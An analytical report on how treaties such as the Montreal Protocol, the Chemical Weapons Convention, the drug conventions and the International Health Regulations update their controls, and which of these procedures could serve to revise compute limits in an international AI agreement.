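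Adjustments like these would be useful in an AI agreement. If one raised an outdated compute limit, the new limit would apply to every party on the same day, so a reluctant party could not hold the others to the old limit by failing to ratify.

The parties have adopted no adjustment since. They took 22 decisions at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, and the Ozone Secretariat's account of the meeting mentions no adjustment. The main result was a budget for the Multilateral Fund of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. There is pressure outside the meetings for faster cuts in HFCs. A few weeks before the Kigali meeting, Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) called for stronger implementation and faster climate action in *10 Years After Kigali*. Because the treaty now lists HFCs, the parties could use an adjustment to bring forward the dates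 for cutting them, though presumably only for parties that have ratified the Kigali Amendment.

The long gap may mean that little remains to adjust. According to the secretariat, the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

### Did the clause make the treaty succeed?

People often credit the protocol's success to the fact that parties can tighten its controls without ratification. The best evidence comes from the Copenhagen meeting, which adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments required developed countries to end halon production and consumption and to cut CFCs by 75 percent from 1 January 1994, and they entered into force in September 1993. The amendment entered into force only in June 1994, and at first for few states. If it had contained these cuts, they would have missed their start date. Even in this case, the adjustments' effect is uncertain,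 because the United States and the European Community had both announced early in 1992 that they would end CFC production by about the end of 1995, and they would probably have done so anyway.

Two comparisons suggest that other causes mattered more than the adjustment clause. The parties could use the clause for methyl bromide, but for some uses growers had no substitute they would accept. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but disagreement over exemptions led the parties to call two extraordinary meetings, in 2004 and 2005, and in 2007 they were still approving about 4,400 tonnes for 2009. The parties could not use the clause to add HFCs to the treaty's controls, but substitutes existed for many uses. The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023.

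Substitutes mattered partly because the companies that made CFCs could expect to sell the replacements, often at higher prices. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments had few firms to regulate. It also helped that the assessment panels included engineers from industry as well as atmospheric scientists. In 2007 the technology panel recommended a faster HCFC phase-out, which made it harder for governments to dismiss the idea as impractical.

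The treaty's trade rules discouraged states from staying outside it. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Under the London Amendment, a state that had not accepted the controls on a chemical counted as a non-party for trade in that chemical. These rules also support the adjustment procedure. A government can escape an adjustment only by leaving the treaty, which no party has done, and it would then lose its legal supply of the controlled chemicals from most of the world.

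The clause probably affected how the parties negotiated. They could accept modest cuts in 1987, when the science was less certain, because they knew they could tighten them later without negotiating a new treaty. But funding, the trade rules and the availability of substitutes gave governments reasons to agree to each tightening, and the clause could only make the agreed cuts take effect sooner.

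Some of these conditions hold better than others for AI. Few companies train the largest models, and advanced chips come from few suppliers, so trade restrictions could work similarly. The condition about substitutes is harder to meet. CFC producers could sell other chemicals for use in refrigerators, whereas an AI developer facing a lower compute limit would look for ways to get the same capability from less computation, and if it succeeded, the limit would need adjusting again.

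## Provisional application before a treaty enters into force

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can bind every party within a year because the protocol is already in force. The parties to a new agreement have no such procedure until enough states have ratified it, but they can agree to apply all or part of the text provisionally in the meantime. They can do the same with an amendment.

### What Article 25 allows

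Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for this or if the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. Unless they agree otherwise, a state can stop doing so by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

That leaves many questions open, which the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) answers from state practice. The guide is not itself binding, but most of it describes existing law. A treaty can require every signatory to apply it provisionally, or let each one opt in or out. If the treaty has no such provision, states can agree to apply it provisionally through a separate treaty, a decision of a conference or international organisation, or a declaration by one state that the others accept. A conference decision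 must reflect the agreement of the states concerned, so a majority could not normally impose provisional application on the others.

Provisional application is legally binding. A state must carry out the provisions in good faith, and it is internationally responsible for breaching them, as it is for any other breach. It cannot use its national law to excuse a breach, just as it could not if the treaty were in force. However, states may write limits based on national law into the agreement itself, and a clause of that kind was decisive in the Yukos case.

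A state can end provisional application much more easily than it can leave a treaty in force. If a treaty in force permits withdrawal but has no exit clause, a party must usually give at least twelve months' notice. The Commission decided not to recommend a notice period for ending provisional application, partly because it had too little practice to base one on. A state can therefore stop on the day the others receive its notice, unless the states have agreed on a longer period. Rights and duties that have already arisen normally continue.

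### Three first agreements

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the longest-running case. Twenty-three governments finished negotiating it in October 1947, together with thousands of tariff cuts, and expected a new International Trade Organization to take it over. Waiting was risky because importers who heard about the cuts might hold back their orders, and the US president's authority from Congress to make trade agreements would run out in mid-1948. Eight governments, including the United States, Britain and France, therefore agreed to apply GATT provisionally from 1 January 1948, two months after settling the text. The International Trade Organization never came into being, and GATT itself never entered into force. Governments applied it provisionally for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it at the start of 1995.

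Two concessions made this easier to accept. A government could leave on 60 days' notice. It could also keep existing laws that conflicted with Part II, which contained most of the rules on matters other than tariffs. Part II required a government to show that subsidised imports had harmed a domestic industry before putting extra duties on them, but this exception let the United States skip that step for decades. The exception did not cover new laws, so it shrank as legislatures replaced old ones.

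GATT was harder to amend than to start applying. In 1955 the parties adopted a protocol to amend Part I, which contained the tariff commitments, but every party had to accept it, and they abandoned it in the late 1960s.

Governments concluded the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident even faster. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Experts drafted the convention in Vienna that summer. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the accident. Any state could declare that it would apply the convention provisionally, and several did, but provisional application explains little of the speed. The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, some governments gave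 theirs by signature alone, and its main duty, to tell other countries promptly about an accident that might affect them, is very easy to accept.

Syria used provisional application to take on its duties under a treaty a month early. On 14 September 2013, about three weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention would enter into force for Syria 30 days later, but Syria declared that it would comply at once. According to the International Law Commission, the convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed one. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, treated the declaration as a request and had it passed on to the parties, none of which objected.

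That falls a little short of the Commission's own rule, which requires the other states to expressly accept such a declaration. The OPCW's Executive Council arguably gave that acceptance on 27 September, when it set a timetable for destroying Syria's weapons. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention entered into force for Syria. The threat of force probably contributed more to that speed than the law did, but it did not bring full compliance. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017.

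### Amendments applied early

The closest precedent for a compute limit is a 1996 change to the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The treaty caps the number of tanks, artillery pieces and other heavy weapons in each region. Russia argued that it could no longer accept the caps on its northern and southern flanks, and on 31 May 1996 the parties agreed on changes. These needed approval by every party, but the parties applied several sections provisionally from the same day. The text, which the International Law Commission reprints among its sample clauses, set provisional application to end on 15 December 1996. The parties later extended the period, and the changes entered into force in May 1997. An end date puts pressure on slow governments to ratify, but it also gives a government that dislikes the deal a chance to reopen it.

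Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights took much longer. Governments opened it for signature in May 2004 to help the European Court of Human Rights with its growing backlog. Among other things, it let one judge instead of three reject a plainly inadmissible case, and three judges instead of seven decide cases on which the law was already settled. Every party to the convention had to ratify it, and by the end of 2006 only Russia had not.

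On 12 May 2009, in Madrid, the parties agreed that any of them could accept these two changes provisionally. A state's declaration took effect on the first day of the following month, and the court used the new procedures only in cases against states that had made one. The International Law Commission lists ten such states, including Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Russia ratified in February 2010, and the protocol entered into force that June. Provisional application therefore helped some states for about a year, after a wait of five years. The new procedures could apply to some states and not others because the court deals with each case separately. In an AI agreement, a state that accepted a lower compute limit provisionally would be at a disadvantage to rivals that kept the old one, so fewer states might volunteer.

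In 1997 the assembly of the World Tourism Organization went further and decided to provisionally apply an amendment that too few states had approved, until enough of them did. The amendment, adopted fourteen years earlier, gave the host country a permanent seat on the executive council. Hardly anyone would object to such a change, so the case is a poor guide to what a conference could do with a contested one.

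The Kigali Amendment let parties opt in to provisional application by declaration, but this clause had little effect because the first limits started only on the day the amendment entered into force. The large producers that ratified late do not seem to have used the clause to accept the limits sooner.

| Text | Agreed | Applied provisionally from | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | October 1947 | January 1948 | Never |
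| Energy Charter Treaty | December 1994 | December 1994 | April 1998 |
| New regional limits on conventional forces | May 1996 | May 1996 | May 1997 |
| Protocol 14 | May 2004 | 2009, for states that opted in | June 2010 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, for Syria | September 2013 | September 2013 | October 2013 |
| Energy Charter Treaty reform | December 2024 | September 2025 | Not by October 2026 |

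### Yukos and the limits of national law

The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investors in energy and, under Article 26, lets them take a government to international arbitration. Article 45 commits each signatory to apply the whole treaty provisionally from signature, as far as doing so is "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". A signatory could opt out by making a declaration when it signed. Russia signed in December 1994, made no such declaration and never ratified.

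Yukos was a large Russian oil company whose best-known shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had become a political opponent of President Putin. From late 2003 the Russian authorities demanded more than $24 billion in tax from it, according to *Hulley v Russia* (2026), a judgment of the High Court of England and Wales. The authorities auctioned its main production company in December 2004 for $9.37 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft soon owned it. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. Three companies that had held a majority of its shares brought claims under Article 26.

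Russia had never ratified the treaty, so the jurisdiction of the tribunal, which sat in The Hague, depended on provisional application. The tribunal ruled in November 2009 that it had jurisdiction. In July 2014 it found that Russia had unlawfully expropriated the investment and ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion in damages, after a 25 percent reduction because Yukos had committed some tax fraud.

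The outcome then depended on the meaning of "inconsistent", which the tribunal and the Dutch courts read differently (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, 2021).

| Decision | When national law stops provisional application | Was Russia bound to arbitrate? |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal, 2009 | When it rules out applying treaties provisionally at all | Yes |
| District Court of The Hague, 2016 | When it conflicts with a particular provision, or gives it no legal basis | No |
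| Court of Appeal of The Hague, 2020 | When it rules out provisional application for particular kinds of provision | Yes |
| Supreme Court, 2021 | Left partly open, but a missing legal basis is not enough | Yes |

The District Court initially set the awards aside. Bird & Bird's *Yukos the saga continues* explains that the court found provisional application of the arbitration clause inconsistent with Russian law. Russia had argued that its law did not allow arbitration over public powers such as taxation, and that under the separation of powers the government could not commit the country to such a clause without parliament's approval.

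The Court of Appeal reinstated the awards, holding that Russian law contained no rule against applying the clause provisionally. It added that Russia would have lost even on its own reading, because Russian foreign investment statutes allowed international arbitration and Russian law let the government provisionally apply even treaties that departed from federal statutes.

The Supreme Court thought the Court of Appeal's interpretation was probably right but did not need to settle it. It rejected the part of Russia's argument that would have required Russian law to provide for this kind of arbitration. The court reasoned that a treaty rule is "not inconsistent" with national law if the two do not conflict, even if national law has no matching rule. Otherwise provisional application would give investors only what national law already gave them. This seems right, because governments mostly sign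 treaties to take on new duties, and few of those duties would have applied early under Russia's reading.

One point remained, because the Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal should have let Russia argue that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that argument in February 2024, mainly because Russia had raised it too late. On 17 October 2025, almost eleven years after Russia first asked a Dutch court to set the awards aside, the Supreme Court dismissed the last appeal. The court called this "a definitive end" to the fight over the award, according to the Associated Press' *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia's final appeal in $50B Yukos case* (2025).

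Collecting the money requires separate court proceedings. In March 2026 the High Court of England and Wales held that the shareholders could enforce the damages with compound interest but, for the time being, not their legal costs. Russia has appealed. In October the English Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million in security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, as Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports. A federal court in Washington was meanwhile considering whether to pause a similar suit, according to Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*.

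In August 2009 Russia gave notice that it would not become a party to the treaty, and its provisional application ended that October. This did not affect the Yukos claims, which concerned earlier events, and the treaty protects investments made during provisional application for 20 years after it ends. Australia, which had also never ratified, gave notice in 2021, and this took effect on 13 December, after 60 days, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty*.

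Yukos shows that a minister's signature can create duties worth tens of billions of dollars before parliament has voted. An AI agreement would carry less of this risk if it gave companies no right to arbitration, because a state that broke a provisional compute limit would then answer only to other states. The exception for national law is also a risk for drafters, since arbitrators and judges in Yukos interpreted its single sentence in three different ways.

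### The same clause in 2024

The parties to the Energy Charter Treaty nevertheless used almost the same sentence again. They began revising the treaty in 2018, partly so that they could stop protecting fossil fuel investments, and reached an agreement in principle in June 2022. Disagreement among EU members then delayed adoption until 3 December 2024 (Tropper, *The Completion of the Modernisation of the ECT*, 2024). The amendments enter into force 90 days after three quarters of the parties have ratified them, and only between parties that have ratified.

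To avoid that wait, the parties decided to apply the amendments provisionally from 3 September 2025, nine months after adoption. The Energy Charter Conference's *Entry into Force and Provisional Application of Amendments* (2024) made this the default. A party could opt out before 3 March 2025, but would then have neither the duties nor the benefits. The amendments also do not apply provisionally where this would be inconsistent with a party's constitution, laws or regulations. A party that decides not to ratify can end provisional application on 60 days' notice.

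Several governments that had voted for the reform opted out of applying it early. *Several States Not Provisionally applying ECT Reform* (2025), from the sustainable development research institute IISD, lists seven that had done so by the end of April 2025, including Japan, Switzerland and Belgium. By the start date, ten of the 40 parties had opted out, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Energy Charter Treaty 2.0* (2025).

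Some of them missed the deadline. Austria invoked the paragraph on national law in a communication that the Energy Charter Secretariat received on 27 August, almost six months after the opt-out period had closed. Romania sent one on 16 September, when the amendments had already applied for thirteen days, and said that its legislation did not allow provisional application. The exception for national law thus worked as a second opt-out with no deadline. A court like the Dutch one in the Yukos case might have asked Romania which law ruled out provisional application, but nobody seems to have challenged the claim. That left 29 parties applying the amendments provisionally.

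The Energy Charter Secretariat's *All News* page lists only two ratifications by the end of October 2026, from Slovakia in March and Croatia in September. The amendments need about 30 to enter into force. During 2026, six parties that had been due to apply the reform provisionally gave notice that they would leave the treaty. A reform that depends on provisional application for years can lose parties faster than it gains ratifications.

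The same meeting also changed an annex, and this worked better. Two sections of the annex entered into force without ratification on 3 September 2025 for every party, including those that had opted out of the amendments. One of these sections ends protection for most new fossil fuel investments in the EU. It was among the parties' most important changes, and it took nine months and didn't need provisional application. For the other changes, Steptoe counts three versions of the old and new rules now in use, depending on whether a state has left the treaty, opted out of the amendments or accepted them early.

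### What it would do for a compute limit

Provisional application would help an AI agreement most at the beginning. Governments could start applying a first training-compute limit on the day they signed, while their parliaments considered the full text. They could also apply the clauses that set up an inspectorate, which would otherwise have no legal basis until the agreement entered into force. The International Law Commission mentions setting up monitoring bodies as one reason for applying part of a treaty early.

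Provisional application suits later updates less well because each state still has to agree, or at least not opt out. If the parties adopted an amendment lowering the compute limit, willing states could apply it at once, but the state with the most to lose could keep to the old limit, just as it could by not ratifying an ordinary amendment. States can also object under tacit acceptance, but a state that objects under SOLAS risks losing recognition of its ships' certificates, whereas a state that declines provisional application usually loses very little.

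Raising an outdated limit would be even harder. According to the Commission, provisional application does not affect the rights of states that take no part in it. A party that had not agreed to it could therefore still hold the others to the old limit.

The right to leave is a bigger problem for AI than it was for trade. Under a 60-day rule, a government could give notice while a company was preparing a large training run, and the company could lawfully start it two months later. Article 25 sets only a default, so drafters could require six months' notice or rule out leaving during the first year. Some governments would then refuse to apply the agreement early, particularly those with the Yukos case in mind.

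The exception for national law is easier to fix. The agreement could require each state to list, by a fixed date, the provisions it cannot apply and the laws that prevent it, and a state would lose the exception for anything it left out. The other parties would then know, before the limit took effect, which states were bound. The exception could also cover only laws that already exist, as GATT's did.

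States could also apply the update procedure itself provisionally. GATT's members met, voted and granted one another exemptions for decades under an agreement that never entered into force. If an AI agreement let a council change the compute limit by vote, and states applied that clause from signature, the council could lower the limit before the agreement entered into force. A state that disliked the result could still leave at short notice.

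## Changes to control lists for chemical weapons and drugs

A state can decline to apply an amendment provisionally, or stop applying it at short notice. States have much less freedom to avoid changes to the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the United Nations drug conventions. The main text of each treaty sets out general duties, and an annex lists the chemicals or drugs those duties cover. The annex can be amended by a faster procedure than the main text. A state accepts that procedure when it ratifies the treaty, so it does not have to ratify each new entry.

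Adding one drug to a control list can create many obligations. Article 2 of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (reprinted by the legal database AustLII) applies all the convention's general control measures to any drug in Schedule I. Parties must confine the drug to medical and scientific use, license the companies that make and trade it, and authorise each import and export. Governments negotiated those measures once, so for a new drug they only have to decide whether it belongs on the list.

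An unlisted drug falls outside the drug conventions' controls, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to make or keep any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, under the general-purpose criterion. The convention's three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules, including a limit of one tonne on the total amount of Schedule 1 chemicals a state may hold. The introduction to the lists, reprinted in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), says that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

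### The simplified procedure for chemicals

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention needs the same votes and ratifications as one to the nuclear test-ban treaty, so a single negative vote stops it. Changes to the annexes can follow a simplified procedure if they concern only "matters of an administrative or technical nature". An opponent can call almost any change political and so dispute whether it qualifies. There is little basis for that objection to changes in the lists of chemicals, because the drafters required all changes to the Annex on Chemicals to use the simplified procedure.

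Under paragraph 5 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments*, a party sends its proposed change to the Director-General of the OPCW, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council, a body of 41 elected states, has 90 days from receipt to recommend that the parties adopt or reject the proposal. The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, where every party has a vote, decides at its next session. The Director-General notifies the parties of an approved change, and it enters into force for all of them 180 days later, unless the Council recommends or the Conference decides on another period.

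The 60 days fall within the Council's 90, so an uncontested change takes about 360 days if everyone uses the full time allowed. The Council can shorten this by making its recommendation early and proposing that the change take effect sooner. Only the 90 days for objections are fixed, so an urgent change could apply four or five months after it is proposed.

An objection delays a change but does not veto it. The test-ban treaty's simplified procedure is almost identical. According to an analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, if the conference cannot reach consensus, it waits 24 hours and can then adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The change binds every party, regardless of how it voted. The Conference under the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same voting rule.

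### Novichok

The parties first used this procedure to change the lists after an attack in England. On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The same chemical killed a woman in nearby Amesbury that summer.

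No Novichok agents were on the lists, although claims about them had been published for years. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, explains that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the agents in 2011 but found nothing they could verify. The published chemical structures contradicted one another. Governments that knew more may also have preferred to say nothing, because listing a weapon means publishing what it is.

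At a Council meeting on 4 April 2018, Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the lists. Two weeks later Russia itself suggested that the Director-General draft changes. But the procedure starts only when a party files a formal proposal, and according to Kelle, the governments asking for action did not fully appreciate this. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands filed one on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack.

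The OPCW then kept almost exactly to the deadlines. The Director-General delivered his evaluation on day 59. On day 90, 14 January 2019, the Council agreed by consensus to recommend adoption. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. Russia had filed a rival proposal on 30 November, covering five groups of chemicals as a package. The Council voted in February to reject it, largely because OPCW staff had found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

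On 9 April, a few days before the deadline, Russia objected to the approval of the three countries' proposal. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference, which did not meet until November. Russia revised its text in the meantime, and on 27 November 2019 the parties adopted both proposals together by consensus. Russia had dropped its objection once the others accepted its additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The Director-General sent the notice on 10 December, and the changes entered into force on 7 June 2020. (Kelle gives 20 June, but the OPCW's own date is exactly 180 days after the notice.)

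That was 27 months after the attack and almost 20 months after the first proposal. If nobody had objected, the three countries' proposal would have entered into force around mid-October 2019, so the objections delayed it by about eight months. Most of that time was spent waiting for the annual session. An AI agreement could shorten the wait by requiring a special session within, say, 30 days of an objection. Even with the delay, the result was much better than the ordinary amendment procedure offered, since Russia could have blocked an ordinary amendment with one negative vote.

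National implementation was easy, at least in Australia. According to *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), the government consulted industry and found no past or current interest in these chemicals. Its matching regulations also took effect on 7 June 2020.

### How the drug conventions add a substance

The 1961 convention covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers most other controlled drugs, including amphetamines, hallucinogens and synthetic cannabinoids. Under both, a party or the World Health Organization (WHO) starts the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General about a substance. A WHO expert committee assesses how harmful and addictive it is and whether it has medical uses. WHO (2026) says it is the only body with a mandate under the conventions to make these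 assessments. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 elected member states, then votes on WHO's recommendation, and its decision applies to more than 180 parties.

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed | Majority of members present and voting | Two thirds of all members, or 36 |
| Date of effect | On receipt of the Secretary-General's notice | 180 days after the notice |
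| Opt-out | None | Partial, in exceptional circumstances |
| Control before a decision | The Commission can require it | Each party need only consider it |

The opt-out is in Article 2(7) of the United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances*. A party that cannot apply all the controls to a new substance must notify the Secretary-General within the 180 days and give its reasons. It must still apply a minimum set, including licences for manufacturers and traders. A party to either convention can also ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review a decision. Under the 1961 convention, the decision stays in effect during the review.

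Article 3 of the 1961 convention allows interim control (the last row of the table). Once somebody has notified a substance, the Commission can, without waiting for WHO's assessment, require all parties to treat it as a Schedule I drug until the Commission makes a final decision. States can prepare for this in national law. For example, Australia's 1967 Narcotic Drugs Act, on the Federal Register of Legislation, lets the government apply such an interim decision by regulation, without a new act of parliament. The governments that negotiated the 1971 convention dropped mandatory interim control, according to *The Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, a 1971 article in the UN's *Bulletin on Narcotics*.

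There is no well-known recent case of the Commission using its interim power. It usually votes on new listings in March, after WHO has finished its assessments, so an interim order would probably save time only if the Commission held an extra meeting. An interim power could be more useful in an AI agreement, where a council that could meet online within days might order a temporary compute limit while its experts worked on a permanent one.

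### One listing, timed

Isotonitazepyne is a nitazene, one of a group of synthetic opioids that are often stronger than fentanyl. Dealers sell some of it as fake medicine, so people can take it without knowing. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) received its first report of the drug in 2023, according to its *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026), although an earlier UNODC notice gives 2024.

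According to UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026), WHO's committee reviewed the drug from 20 to 22 October 2025, and WHO sent its recommendation to the Secretary-General on 27 November. At its session of 9 to 13 March 2026, the Commission voted to add the drug to Schedule I of the 1961 convention. The vote was 48 to none, with Qatar abstaining, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. The Secretary-General sent the notice on 29 May, and the controls applied from that day.

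At the same session, the Commission added the synthetic cannabinoid MDMB-FUBINACA to the 1971 convention, so the two treaties can be compared directly.

| | Novichok agents | Isotonitazepyne (1961 convention) | MDMB-FUBINACA (1971 convention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack or report | March 2018 | 2023 or 2024 | 2015 |
| Formal proposal or WHO recommendation | 16 October 2018 | 27 November 2025 | 27 November 2025 |
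| Decision | 27 November 2019 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Notice | 10 December 2019 | 29 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| In force | 7 June 2020 | 29 May 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Proposal to entry into force | Almost 20 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Six months is fast for a binding change to a treaty with so many parties, but part of the delay was avoidable. The Secretary-General sent the notice about eleven weeks after the vote (in 2025, it took almost three months). Sending it within a week would have brought isotonitazepyne under control in March. The six months also exclude WHO's review before the recommendation and the roughly two years when the drug was already on sale.

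Nobody opposed this listing, perhaps because members expected no immediate costs. Ghana said after the vote that it foresaw none because its officials had not detected the new substances in the country. Contested changes take longer. WHO recommended easing the controls on cannabis in January 2019, and the Commission took until December 2020 to accept one part of the advice, by 27 votes to 25. That margin was enough because the decision required only a simple majority.

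### Why chemists stay ahead of the lists

A chemist can slightly alter the molecule of a listed drug to make a new one that has much the same effect but is not on any list. At the March 2026 session, the American delegate complained of "pernicious profiteers" who "tinker with chemical structures" to get round the rules. For example, according to the WHO assessment reprinted in the FDA's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026), isotonitazepyne closely resembles protonitazepyne, which the Commission had listed just a year earlier. The two molecules contain the same atoms, with one short carbon chain attached differently. Because the protonitazepyne listing did not cover isotonitazepyne, the Commission had to go through the whole procedure again.

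UNODC had recorded 1,300 new psychoactive substances by March 2025 (*Five NPS and one medicine "scheduled" at the 68th Session*, 2025) and 1,444 a year later (*Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session*, 2026). That is an increase of roughly 140 in a year when the Commission listed three. The comparison overstates the problem, because many of these drugs disappear from the market quickly and UNODC tries to direct WHO to the most harmful and persistent ones. But the gap is also wide among the nitazenes. UNODC (2025) had received reports of 30 of them by mid-2025, and the Commission had listed ten since 2021.

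The usual response is to list whole families of substances. The Chemical Weapons Convention has done this from the start. Its entry for the nerve agent sarin also covers a large number of related molecules, and most of the 2019 additions do the same. One of these additions fixes the core of the molecule and lets four attached groups vary, with up to ten carbon atoms in each. Even counting only unbranched carbon chains, it covers more than 6,000 compounds, most of which nobody has ever made. Some governments also list drugs by family in national law. China told the Commission that it already controls nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids this way.

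Even a listing that covers a whole family of chemicals can leave out similar ones. In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW analysed his samples at Germany's request and found a nerve agent that was not on any of the lists, although it combined features of several of the new entries. With drugs, a ban on one family may push producers into another. Many analysts think that China's control of all fentanyl-type drugs in 2019 contributed to the rise of nitazenes, and in February 2026 UNODC reported an increase in yet another group of opioids, the orphines.

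Broad families also have drawbacks. They can include compounds that would make useful medicines, so the law needs exemptions for research. Under the drug conventions, WHO would also have to certify that molecules nobody has tested are harmful, which is probably one reason the Commission mostly lists drugs one at a time.

A government can control drugs without defining them chemically. Since 2024 Singapore has controlled new drugs according to their capacity to produce a psychoactive effect, as its delegate explained in CND Blog's *Plenary Wednesday morning session 2* (2026). Such a rule is hard for a chemist to evade, but a prosecutor has to prove the effect, and a company can't just look up whether its product is legal. The general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar strength and weakness. Under it, the poison used on Navalny was a chemical weapon regardless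 of what the lists contained, but no state had to declare that chemical and inspectors had no routine way to look for it. Kelle concluded that lists can never fully implement a general ban, and recommended that the parties reaffirm the criterion at their 2023 review conference, which ended without an agreed final document.

A training-compute limit is already closer to listing a family of chemicals than to listing a single one, because it covers every model above a certain number of operations, whatever its design. Developers could still avoid the limit, for example by using one model to generate training data for another, or by getting more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Drafters could count the compute used to generate training data as training compute. They could also copy the general-purpose criterion by forbidding models with certain dangerous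 capabilities, and use the compute limit to decide which developers must report and accept inspections. An outdated limit would then weaken inspections, but dangerous models would still be illegal.

### Different lists under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants also lists its substances in annexes, but it lets states refuse new listings. After a scientific committee has reviewed a chemical, the parties decide whether to list it. The listing takes effect one year after the depositary's notice, except for parties that opt out within that year, so silence counts as acceptance. A state can instead declare when it joins that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing, as Australia, India and China did.

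These declarations help explain why Bélanger and Morin found that Australia had accepted none of the 20 added substances, India eight and China eleven. Their counts are from 2023 or earlier and may have risen since. A state that has not accepted a listing may still restrict the chemical under its own law, but it has no duty to the other parties to do so.

Commercial interests probably explain part of the contrast with Novichok. No company was openly making Novichok agents, and the nitazenes that the Commission listed in 2026 had no known medical use. The Stockholm lists include pesticides, flame retardants and chemicals for firefighting foam, all of which had legitimate makers and buyers. A compute limit looks more like a Stockholm listing in this respect, since it would restrict companies that have invested heavily in a lawful business.

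Under a procedure like the one for chemical weapons, a state that hosts such companies could object to a new compute limit and force a vote, but the limit would still bind it if it lost. It would therefore have good reason to ask for a Stockholm-style declaration before joining. If the other parties allowed this, they could add entries or lower limits within months, but the new rules might not apply where most large models were being trained.

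## The International Health Regulations and their shortened deadlines

Under the International Health Regulations, as under the Stockholm Convention, a state can refuse a change and stay in the treaty. The regulations are WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks that could cross borders. Governments must watch for such outbreaks, report them to WHO, and avoid needless restrictions on travel and trade. The current version dates from 2005, and states amended it in 2014, 2022 and 2024. Unusually, the 2022 amendment shortened the deadlines for later amendments.

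### Rules that bind members unless they reject them

Article 21 of WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly, where every WHO member has a vote, adopt regulations on five subjects: measures against the spread of disease, the names of diseases and causes of death, diagnostic methods, the quality of medicines, and the advertising and labelling of medicines. A simple majority is enough to adopt them, though the Assembly prefers consensus.

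Article 22 makes ratification unnecessary. Regulations come into force for all members after "due notice", except those that reject them or make reservations in time, according to the English text reprinted in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). A reservation lets a state accept a regulation with stated exceptions. However many states reject an amendment, it still takes effect for the others, whereas enough objections would block one at IMO or ICAO.

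The constitution leaves the length of the period for rejecting to the notice, and Article 59 of the regulations sets the number of months. The Assembly can therefore change the deadline in the same way as any other rule in the regulations. IMO and ICAO could not change theirs so easily, because their minimum periods are in the treaties, and states would have to ratify or explicitly accept a change.

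### The 2022 amendment

The United States proposed shorter deadlines, among other changes, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Parties must receive at least four months' notice of an amendment. WHO sent them the proposal on 20 January 2022, and the Assembly adopted the new deadlines on 28 May, just over four months later. Fletcher (2022), in *Assembly Approves Process to Update International Health Regulations on Pandemic Response*, reports that the resolution cut the time amendments needed to take effect from two years to one.

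The new Article 59, in the resolution that WHO published, counts both periods from the Director-General's notice of the adopted text.

| Period, in months | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation before the Assembly | 4 | 4 |
| Notice to the last day for rejecting | 18 | 10 |
| Last day for rejecting to entry into force | 6 | 2 |
| Shortest total | 28 | 16 |

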